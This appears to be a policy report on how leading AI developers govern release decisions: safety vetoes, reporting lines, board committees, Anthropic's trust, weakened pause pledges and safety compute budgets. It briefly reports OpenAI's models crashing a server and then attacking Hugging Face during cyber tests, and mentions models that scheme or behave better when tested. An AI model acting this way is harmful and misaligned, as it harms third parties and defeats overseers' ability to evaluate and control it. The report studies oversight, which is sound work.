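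| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Delay that the Chief AI Officer can end | Whether the director's refusal can stand |
| xAI | Nobody named | None stated | Who can set a benchmark result aside |

### How the raters judged these arrangements

SaferAI's marks do not rank the developers in the same order as this table. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 75% each for their go/no-go protocols, and gave xAI 10%. The three high scorers give their safety functions quite different powers, but all of them explain how they decide.

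The marks are also imprecise, so a gap of 25 points between two companies on one of these criteria may mean little. In the Future of Life Institute table of SaferAI's July 2025 scores, OpenAI had 50% for its go/no-go protocol, the same as Google DeepMind. OpenAI's mark later rose to 75%, but the company hadn't revised its framework between the two assessments, so the rise probably reflects a different reading of the same words. Over the same period, its mark for having people who can challenge management fell from 75% to 50%.

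Even after that fall, OpenAI scored higher on challenge than Anthropic, which got 25%. Stelling and colleagues looked for a standing group that argues with management, and OpenAI has one in the SAG. Anthropic collects criticism but has no permanent group whose job is to provide it. Its RSO can apparently refuse a release, a stronger power that the challenge criterion doesn't measure.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers paid more attention to who can overrule whom. They advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If OpenAI did this and the board committee kept its power to reverse decisions, the SAG would have a veto that only the board could override, two grades above the power only to delay a release. But the SAG's members are themselves OpenAI leaders, so the change would achieve most if their pay and promotion didn't depend on the people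 pressing for the launch.

The institute finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and advises the company to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. At xAI, the reviewers found no defined decision-maker and no body to advise, audit or oversee one, and concluded that the company's thresholds were "effectively non-binding". They criticised Meta because its board has no stated power over deployment decisions, but their main recommendations to the company concern other matters.

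The reviewers counted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in its favour, and none of their main recommendations would change how the company approves a release. They asked it to reverse the weakening of its commitment to pause. Even the best approval procedure of the five companies can leave the officer in charge with little to enforce if the company's commitments are weak.

### A safety veto or an accountable chief executive?

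It isn't obvious that a safety officer should be able to overrule the chief executive. Supporters of a veto point to the chief executive's incentives. A launch brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its rivals, while the harm is uncertain and may fall mostly on other people. Even a sincere chief executive may find reassuring test results more convincing than worrying ones.

A safety officer's incentives may lead them to veto too many releases. If they approve a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network, people will ask why they approved it, but if they hold back a harmless model for three months, the people who would have benefited will probably never know. Supporters of the veto can reply that refusing too often is the better mistake when the harm is severe, because the company can release a delayed model later but can't undo an epidemic.

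That reply is weaker if other companies release similar models in the meantime. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. If Anthropic is right, that is a reason to leave the decision with somebody who considers competitors and benefits as well as test results, usually the chief executive.

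A narrower veto would address much of this objection. The safety officer could rule only on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard the company set in advance. The chief executive would decide everything else. Similarly, a fire inspector can keep a new hotel closed until its fire doors work, but has no say in whether the town needs another hotel.

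Requiring a safety officer's signature can weaken accountability. A chief executive who decides alone can't blame anyone else, but one who needs the officer's signature can point to it after an accident. Product engineers may also come to treat safety as the officer's job. SaferAI's rule that a risk officer should not own the risks reflects a similar concern. Requiring two signatures, as Anthropic appears to do, helps somewhat because both signers answer for a release that goes wrong and neither can approve one alone.

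A veto can also be too drastic to use. An officer who refuses a launch may personally cost the company a quarter's revenue and lose their job before the next launch, whereas an adviser can report inadequate safeguards without causing that loss. Some officers would rather lower their standards than face that conflict. One compromise is to let the chief executive override a refusal, but only in writing, with reasons, and after telling the board. Anthropic has part of this arrangement, because the board and the LTBT receive the internal criticism of a Risk Report along with the decision. However, they normally receive it after the approval, when preventing anything would require reversing a decision.

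The case for a veto is strongest when the veto is narrow, and a chief executive who still makes all the other decisions loses little by granting it. But a narrow veto needs a fixed standard, and developers have been loosening their standards.

### How weaker pause commitments affect a veto

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot make it safe enough. A safety officer who refuses a launch by citing a promise that covers the situation is in a much stronger position than one who refuses because the model seems too dangerous.

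GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. By May 2025, the company had loosened this commitment, promising only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't provide the required safeguards immediately. It also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent protections.

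The February 2026 rewrite went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training when it could not be certain of safety, and that a board member wrote that it should not be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and ordered them not to untie him, however much he begged. A pause commitment similarly gives a safety officer an advance order to hold to if the company's leaders later want to continue. Without one, the officer has to oppose them on personal judgment alone.

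Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

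Neither promise applies if a single careless rival has an equally capable model, because Anthropic is then not in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong protections. But commercial pressure is likely to be greatest in that situation, and an RSO would most need a rule to cite then.

The term "highly capable" narrows the promises further. It covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. The July revision clarified that a model doesn't qualify merely because research would be much slower without it. If other factors slow the work as much as AI tools speed it up, the overall pace stays the same and the model is not "highly capable". A model that helped people make chemical weapons but met neither test would not trigger either promise to delay.

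The RSO still has some rules to enforce. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters that block dangerous requests. A release with weaker filters would break that commitment. In version 3.1, the company also made explicit that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases its promises do not cover. Pausing in those cases is a choice, whereas under the old policy the RSO could cite an obligation to pause.

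The two policies would work differently if a model's safeguards needed another two months of work while a careless competitor sold something similar. Under the 2023 policy, if the safeguards were required at that danger level, an RSO could tell the chief executive that the company had promised to wait. Under the current policy, the RSO can refuse to approve the Risk Report, but the chief executive can reply that no rule requires a delay. If the company relies heavily on the comparison with its competitor, the board and the LTBT must also approve. The current policy therefore adds people who can refuse but removes much of the rule they would have enforced.

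Other developers have moved in the same direction. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has weakened its own. If OpenAI lowers a requirement because a rival has released a similar model, its Safety Advisory Group has to judge the safeguards by the lower standard, so the group's advice may change without anyone overriding it.

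One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes several people who share its concerns, which is a reason for some caution about their view of how much harm the retreat has done. The retreat itself is clear from Anthropic's own text, where the company writes that it cannot commit unilaterally to following its recommendations for the industry.

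The earlier commitments were not very strong either. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on whether they would halt development when their safeguards fell short, and none scored above 50%. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level but did not mention withdrawing a model already in use. Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so a second model with the same dangerous ability might not have counted. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so even a safety officer with a binding veto would have to argue about which risks are justifiable.

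## Whom does the safety function report to, and what can the board do?

Among the five AI Safety Index companies with a published safety framework, only Meta has clearly identified its senior safety manager and that manager's boss. Its Director of Alignment and Risk reports to the Chief AI Officer. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed more about the bodies above management. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind and xAI name neither a risk executive nor a board committee in their frameworks.

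### What a manager controls

A head of safety who objects to a launch may be disagreeing with the person who sets their salary and can promote or dismiss them. That person also decides which meetings the head of safety attends, and usually passes their findings on to senior executives. A manager can therefore weaken an objection without overruling it, for example by leaving it off the agenda until launch day, or by describing a failed safeguard to the chief executive as work in progress.

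A head of product has the most to lose from bad news, because a delay counts against their own targets. But a safety team inside the product organisation has the advantage of hearing early about new features and changed launch dates. A head of research understands the tests better and has no sales target, but usually wants to train the next model quickly. That is a problem when the danger arises during training, because the head of research may be the person who decides whether to continue.

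If the head of safety reports to the chief executive, nobody in between can filter the findings, but the head of safety may have to oppose their own boss. Reporting to the board solves this problem if the directors also control the head of safety's pay and dismissal. An invitation to address the board twice a year helps much less. Even a real reporting line to the board has drawbacks, because engineers may stop confiding in somebody they regard as the directors' inspector, and directors can't supervise daily work.

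Companies can split the safety function's reporting line between management and the board. Internal auditors, for example, often answer to the chief executive for administration and to the board's audit committee for their findings. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European code of practice has a similar division. Companies that sign it designate a member of management to support and monitor the handling of the gravest risks, and someone else to assure the board that the process is adequate. A company could also protect its head of safety by requiring the board's consent to dismiss them. The institute's descriptions of the five developers don't include such a rule.

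### The reporting lines on record

The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, so the table may miss later appointments. "Not stated" means the institute's account doesn't include the information. The company may have published it elsewhere.

| Developer | Most senior safety role | Answers to | Route around that manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Not stated | Staff can take complaints about the RSO to a board member |
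| OpenAI | Heads of Safety Systems and of Alignment | Not stated | A board committee can demand reports from the company's leaders |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | Staff can report breaches to an internal governance function |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Escalation procedures, with no recipient named |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not stated | Staff can approach government agencies about imminent threats |

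Anthropic defines the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) only as a staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the RSO could be a founder who talks to the chief executive every day or a manager three levels below, and could have another job. The RSO interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules.

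Staff who don't trust the RSO with such a report can take it to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a director. These routes protect staff from a bad RSO, but give a good RSO no protection from the chief executive. Directors might still notice a dispute between the RSO and the chief executive in the internal criticism of a Risk Report, though they normally see that criticism only after the decision.

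In the institute's survey, OpenAI said that Johannes Heidecke leads Safety Systems and Mia Glaese leads Alignment. It listed projects ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to research on models that scheme against their developers. Findings about a new model reach the company's leaders through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and employees can read summaries of the SAG's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits. That makes it harder for an executive to conceal the SAG's objections, since employees may already know about them.

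The survey answers are probably out of date. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company's head of safety systems announced their departure in July, days before OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also describes significant turnover among the company's safety staff. Such departures can change reporting lines, because companies often divide a departing executive's teams among the remaining managers.

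At Meta, employees' reports of breaches go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and an internal governance function that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. The governance function could let staff bypass the Chief AI Officer, depending on whom it reports to, but the institute's account doesn't include that information.

Google DeepMind writes that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibility for risk at every level, but the institute found no executive risk officer in its framework. An earlier version had assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company applied the framework. The company may well have a senior person in charge of these risks, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether that person reports to a product manager or to the chief executive. At xAI, no internal body supports or monitors the risk owners.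 The company has a written procedure for staff to contact the government, but none for them to contact its board.

### The executive risk officer

SaferAI's criterion for an executive risk officer comes closest to grading a reporting line. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, which the Future of Life Institute published, Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received 0%. The later assessment by Stelling and colleagues left all five scores unchanged and covered seven other companies. Of those, G42 received 25% for its chief responsible AI officer, and Cohere received 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist. The other five received 0%.

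Meta's score of zero predates its April 2026 framework, which describes a Director of Alignment and Risk. That role would probably raise the score now, though perhaps not by much, because SaferAI wants a risk officer to be independent of the risks. Meta's director is responsible for deployments as well as for assessing whether they are safe.

A company can do well on this criterion without naming the officer's manager, as Anthropic did with its score of 75%. The score is good evidence that Anthropic has put somebody in charge of its policy, but weak evidence of how safely that person can disagree with the chief executive.

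### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the SSC under the nonprofit's board, not the board of the corporation that builds and sells the models. OpenAI agreed to a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

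OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes a weaker power, which lets the committee reverse decisions that executives have already made. Under the memorandum, executives need the committee's approval first. That is close to a binding veto, but directors hold it, and the company's safety staff still only advise.

The attorneys general also required the corporation's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors have no such rule. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' interests against the public's, so raising lost revenue when they debate a release is part of their job.

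The scope of the SSC's power depends on what "safety and security" means. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A launch decision surely counts. Resuming testing after a security scare might count, and training a model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to monitor is a more doubtful case. The campaign wants OpenAI to publish the contract's wording, which would settle at least some of these cases.

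The SSC's membership is also a weak point. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and is barred from the corporation's, though he may observe all the corporation's board and committee meetings. In September 2026, every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the corporation, so the rest of the SSC helped to run the business that the committee checks. Those directors must attend annual training on their separate duties to the two boards, but training doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

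Both states required OpenAI to reduce this overlap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, must be off the corporation's board within a year. California set an equivalent condition. A month before the late October 2026 deadline, OpenAI still hadn't named the second person. It had instead added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain observes that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which may give them another conflict of interest.

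The conditions are more binding than a public announcement because California can take a dispute to court and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum requires the nonprofit only to give the state advance notice before materially changing the SSC's authority, not to get the attorney general's consent. OpenAI could in principle weaken the committee this way, though it would risk a dispute with the office that allowed the restructuring.

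### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has put its independent check above the board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that a public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but that the legal form doesn't make them accountable to the public. Stockholders normally choose the directors and can replace those who give up too much profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is meant to change this by letting people with no financial stake choose most of the board.

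According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They also receive advance notice of certain important board actions.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share offering, the trust can elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Two of the co-founders are on the board: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair.

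The right to fill most of a board's seats doesn't guarantee a majority of its directors if a seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), described the company's seven-seat board as it stood in early October, before the offering. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. Until the trust filled its fourth seat, its directors therefore could not have blocked a release that the other three all supported.

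The trust itself can also be overruled. loops found nothing in the company's earlier charter that would let shareholders do so, and guessed that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This may be reasonable protection against trustees who stray from the trust's purpose. It also means that the trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree, as they might if a cautious board threatened a product that had made many of them rich.

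The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, whose interest is more likely to be financial.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees in office in October, when a fifth seat was empty. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic says it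 wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but Lichtenberg's descriptions of the four don't mention expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety.

Anthropic briefs the trustees on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses, which is much of what they would need to judge a release, but they can rarely act directly on this information. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company by advising it and electing directors. The main exception is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires both the trust and the board to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. That power is less secure than the trust's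 right to elect directors because it comes from a company policy. Under the version that Stelling and colleagues read, the board approved the policy and Anthropic only consulted the trust about changes.

Anthropic's board could presumably stop any release, since directors can overrule or replace a chief executive. The policy doesn't set out how they would do this in ordinary cases, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether the board or the trust could veto a decision made by the chief executive and the RSO.

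### The boards of Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Meta writes that its board oversees the company's products and regulatory compliance, but its framework doesn't specify any power for the board over releases. The institute found no board-level risk or audit committee in Google DeepMind's framework. The board ultimately responsible for Google DeepMind is that of its parent, Alphabet. Its directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and much else, so an AI release would get little of their time unless it raised serious concerns. The institute found no oversight body of any kind for xAI.

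American stock exchanges require listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta to have audit committees, and either company's directors can already ask about a dangerous model. But neither company's safety framework requires a committee to ask, or requires managers to give it the test results. The White House accord may change this, because it calls for an independent board committee at each signatory to receive reports on safety controls.

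### Why Anthropic and OpenAI lead on different criteria

The first percentage in each cell below is SaferAI's mark from July 2025, and the second is from the later assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Other oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% → 75% | 25% → 25% | 75% → 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% → 0% | 90% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
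| Google DeepMind | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% or less | 50% → 10% |
| Meta | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% or less | 0% → 0% |
| xAI | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% or less | 0% → 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic found different ways to keep investors and managers from deciding everything. OpenAI began with a nonprofit board, so it could give a committee of that board power over the business. Anthropic had an ordinary company board and created a trust to choose its members. Within management, OpenAI relies on a group, the SAG, while Anthropic relies on one officer. SaferAI gives separate marks for an officer, a board committee and an outside body, so each company's marks are high for the arrangements it has and low for the rest.

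SaferAI averages the two oversight criteria, which gave Anthropic 50% and OpenAI 45% in July 2025. The scores are similar, but the two companies' oversight bodies have quite different powers. OpenAI's SSC can forbid an imminent launch, which Anthropic's LTBT usually can't do. The LTBT can gradually replace most of the board, while the SSC has no formal say over who runs the company.

The October 2025 restructuring has also made SaferAI's categories harder to apply. The SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit, not of the corporation, so a strict rater could count it as a body outside the company's board and move OpenAI's 90% from one column to the other. The average would stay the same because the criteria have equal weights, but OpenAI's scores would look more like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's score for other oversight bodies may have fallen from 50% to 10% only because its framework no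 longer names its councils.

Outside the five, Naver matches OpenAI's 90% for a board committee, so a strong mark here doesn't depend on having OpenAI's unusual structure.

### Can part-time directors judge a release?

Directors may meet too rarely and know too little to use a veto well. The SSC consists entirely of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Two of Anthropic's four trustees run other organisations. People in this position may approve whatever the executives recommend, and then their approval adds little except reassurance. They may also refuse a release because of a frightening test result that a specialist would recognise as harmless.

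A committee that meets every month or two could easily have missed the whole sequence of decisions and incidents surrounding the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the company's models on 27 June, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The attack followed, and the company took another week to realise that its own models were responsible. It isn't publicly known whether anybody had told the SSC about the earlier incidents.

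However, the people who missed the danger in June worked at OpenAI full time, had technical knowledge, and had the logs in front of them. An outsider might have done better by asking why the company was restarting tests three days after a crash, because they had no test schedule to keep. The episode is at least as good a reason to tell directors sooner as it is to leave them out.

Releases also suit a committee better than incidents do. Executives know weeks ahead that they want to launch a model, and the test results and the SAG's advice already exist in writing. Without repeating the biology, the directors can ask whether the testers finished, whether anybody on the SAG disagreed, and why the leadership rejected a recommendation. These questions can slow a launch without a formal refusal. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the SSC had twice formally asked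 for a delay, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that the company hadn't pushed back.

This is useful evidence that at least one board committee does more than approve what it receives. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and without the names of the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether the directors caught serious problems or waited for paperwork. A company that never pushes back may respect the committee, or the committee may have made only requests that the company could easily accept.

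The objection therefore has more force against relying on directors alone than against letting them make the final decision on a release. Directors can probably judge a well-prepared case, but they can't go looking for one nobody has brought them. The SSC is exposed to this problem. Its chair is entitled to the information that the corporation shares with its own board, but that doesn't help if executives haven't told that board either. The committee can demand further reports, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong. The quickest remedy would be to let safety staff take concerns to the committee without going through an executive. The California memorandum doesn't give OpenAI's safety leads that right.

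## Does any developer protect its safety budget?

Even a safety team that can take its concerns to the directors needs staff and computing power to identify risks. In 2023 OpenAI promised computing power for safety research, but insiders later said the company never delivered it. Anthropic and Meta now promise sufficient resources for managing risk, and several developers have accepted a similar duty under a European code of practice. None of these promises both states an amount and prohibits the developer from taking it back.

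A protected budget gives a safety team authority because the team can spend it on work that others in the company would rather not see. Suppose a safety researcher suspects that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, and checking this would take 500 chips for a month. The researcher can start immediately if the team has a protected budget, but otherwise has to ask an executive who may want the same chips to finish the model. That executive can block the investigation just by saying the chips are in use.

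An unprotected budget also gives managers a quiet way to punish a team. After an unwelcome finding, they can cut its computing power for the next quarter without overruling or dismissing anyone. A veto over releases is then little help, because the team may be unable to run the tests that would give it grounds for a veto.

### What protection requires

If managers are to leave a budget alone, and outsiders are to know that they have, the company needs to settle five things:

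1. The amount or share. Almost any figure can count as "sufficient".
2. The base, if the promise is a share. Ten percent of the chips used for research may be far fewer than ten percent of all the company's chips, many of which are busy answering customers.
3. The holder, a named person or team who can spend the budget without asking permission. If it belongs to "safety" in general, executives can fill it with work that they wanted for the product anyway.
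4. The rule on reallocation, covering who can take resources back, when, and with whose consent. It should also cover queues, since a team entitled to 1,000 chips gets little from them if product jobs always run first.
5. A report on delivery, which compares what the team used with what the company promised.

A safety budget is protected by whoever holds it and by the rule on reallocating it. A company could keep both private, along with the amount, and the budget would still be protected, but a rater would have to take the company's word for it.

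### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

The plan depended on computing power. The team wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast numbers of chips to greatly scale up its work.

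Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said leadership routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source it couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas.

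The sources were anonymous, and some had reason to resent the company. But after resigning, Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The evidence that the team was short of compute is therefore fairly good, but it's less clear that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was so loose.

One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total at the end. The last reading fits the research plan rather well, because the team would have needed most of its chips after it had built the automated researcher, though it also sounds like an excuse. It would have given OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver.

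OpenAI also promised the computing power to a problem rather than a team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so those teams' work could also count towards the 20%. But OpenAI described the effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so the filters on its products should not count.

The pledge therefore specified an amount and part of a base, but it named no clear holder, set no rule on reallocation and promised no report. The team relied on Sutskever's standing to get its compute. Several sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips.

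Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, even a team whose co-leader was a cofounder, the chief scientist and a director couldn't get its allocation. Either account is a reason to doubt that a good reporting line alone can protect a budget.

### What replaced it

After the team was disbanded, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. In the remarks that Kahn quotes, they didn't say what share of computing power safety research would now get. By 2026 OpenAI's safety research was spread over several groups. The company's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute mention a project called "Automating Alignment", so part of the old plan seems to have survived.

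OpenAI has also pointed to a much larger sum, the initial $25 billion that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed for health and for technical solutions to "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within twelve months. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience work, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

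Because this money belongs to the foundation, it is probably harder for a product manager to take than the Superalignment team's chips were. But it isn't a budget for the company's own safety staff, who may need to run an urgent test on an unreleased model. The $25 billion also covers curing diseases, and OpenAI didn't give the split in its survey answer. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two organisations may not set their priorities very independently.

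### How a share of "secured" computing power shrinks

A share of what a company has already secured is a fixed quantity, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips when it makes OpenAI's promise and doubles its stock every year. In year *n*, 20% of the original stock is 20% ÷ 2^(*n*−1) of the current stock. The table gives the results for the readings of the pledge that the Superalignment team considered, with the share of the current stock in brackets.

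| Year | All chips | 20% of the original stock each year | 5% of the original stock each year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| 2 | 200,000 | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 1,000 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400,000 | 20,000 (5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 1,000 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800,000 | 20,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (0.6%) | 17,000 (2.1%) |
| Total chip-years | 1,500,000 | 80,000 (5.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) | 20,000 (1.3%) |

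Even on the most generous of these readings, the safety researchers get about 5% of the computing power over the four years. A promise of 20% of each year's stock would have given them 300,000 chip-years, nearly four times as much. The real gap would probably be wider, because newer chips are faster and the original ones wear out.

"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it might include chips that the company has ordered but not received. If this developer had already signed contracts for all 800,000, 20% would be 160,000 chips, more than it owned in the first year.

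A shrinking share doesn't always hurt safety research. With a fixed number of chips, researchers who study small models can run the same experiments in the fourth year as in the first. But researchers who need to test the company's newest model can run fewer tests every year if each model takes more computing power to run than the last.

### "Sufficient resources" at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for overseeing how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". It doesn't specify an amount, and "overseeing" suggests that somebody else allocates the resources while the RSO checks that there are enough. An RSO who finds too few has no stated right to more, but could use the power to approve releases and refuse to approve a model until the testers had enough chips to finish.

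The clause covers only what the policy requires. An RSO could use it to demand enough testers for a Risk Report, but probably not to defend long-term research that no report depends on. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedure, not results, so a reviewer might confirm that the RSO had looked at the budget without judging whether it was large enough.

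Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes the company's Chief AI Officer responsible for giving the Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This clause is better than Anthropic's because it identifies who must provide the resources and who should receive them, and it sets a standard that outsiders can partly check. For example, if other developers were running trials to see whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, and Meta was running none, someone could reasonably ask whether the director had enough money.

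However, the Chief AI Officer is also the director's boss, so a director who is short of chips has to complain to the person who withheld them. Meta also promises the internal team that reviews its risk management "sufficient access and resources", again without giving a figure.

Meta does commit to describing the time and resources that went into its safety tests in the reports it publishes with new models. Readers could use these reports to spot a sharp fall from one model to the next, but not to learn what the director had requested and been refused. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing power during one week in July 2026 has a similar use. The estimate describes past use, and the company could have halved that share the following week without breaking a promise.

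### Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the European code

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define who is responsible for "systemic risks", the gravest risks from the most advanced models (Measure 8.1). They also agree to give those people appropriate resources (Measure 8.2). The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* divides the responsibilities into four and describes an arrangement that normally satisfies Measure 8.1.

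| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking the risk process, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or product development |
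| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar |
| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A board committee or another suitable independent body |

Smaller companies can use simpler versions. One director may take the main responsibility for oversight, for example, in place of a committee.

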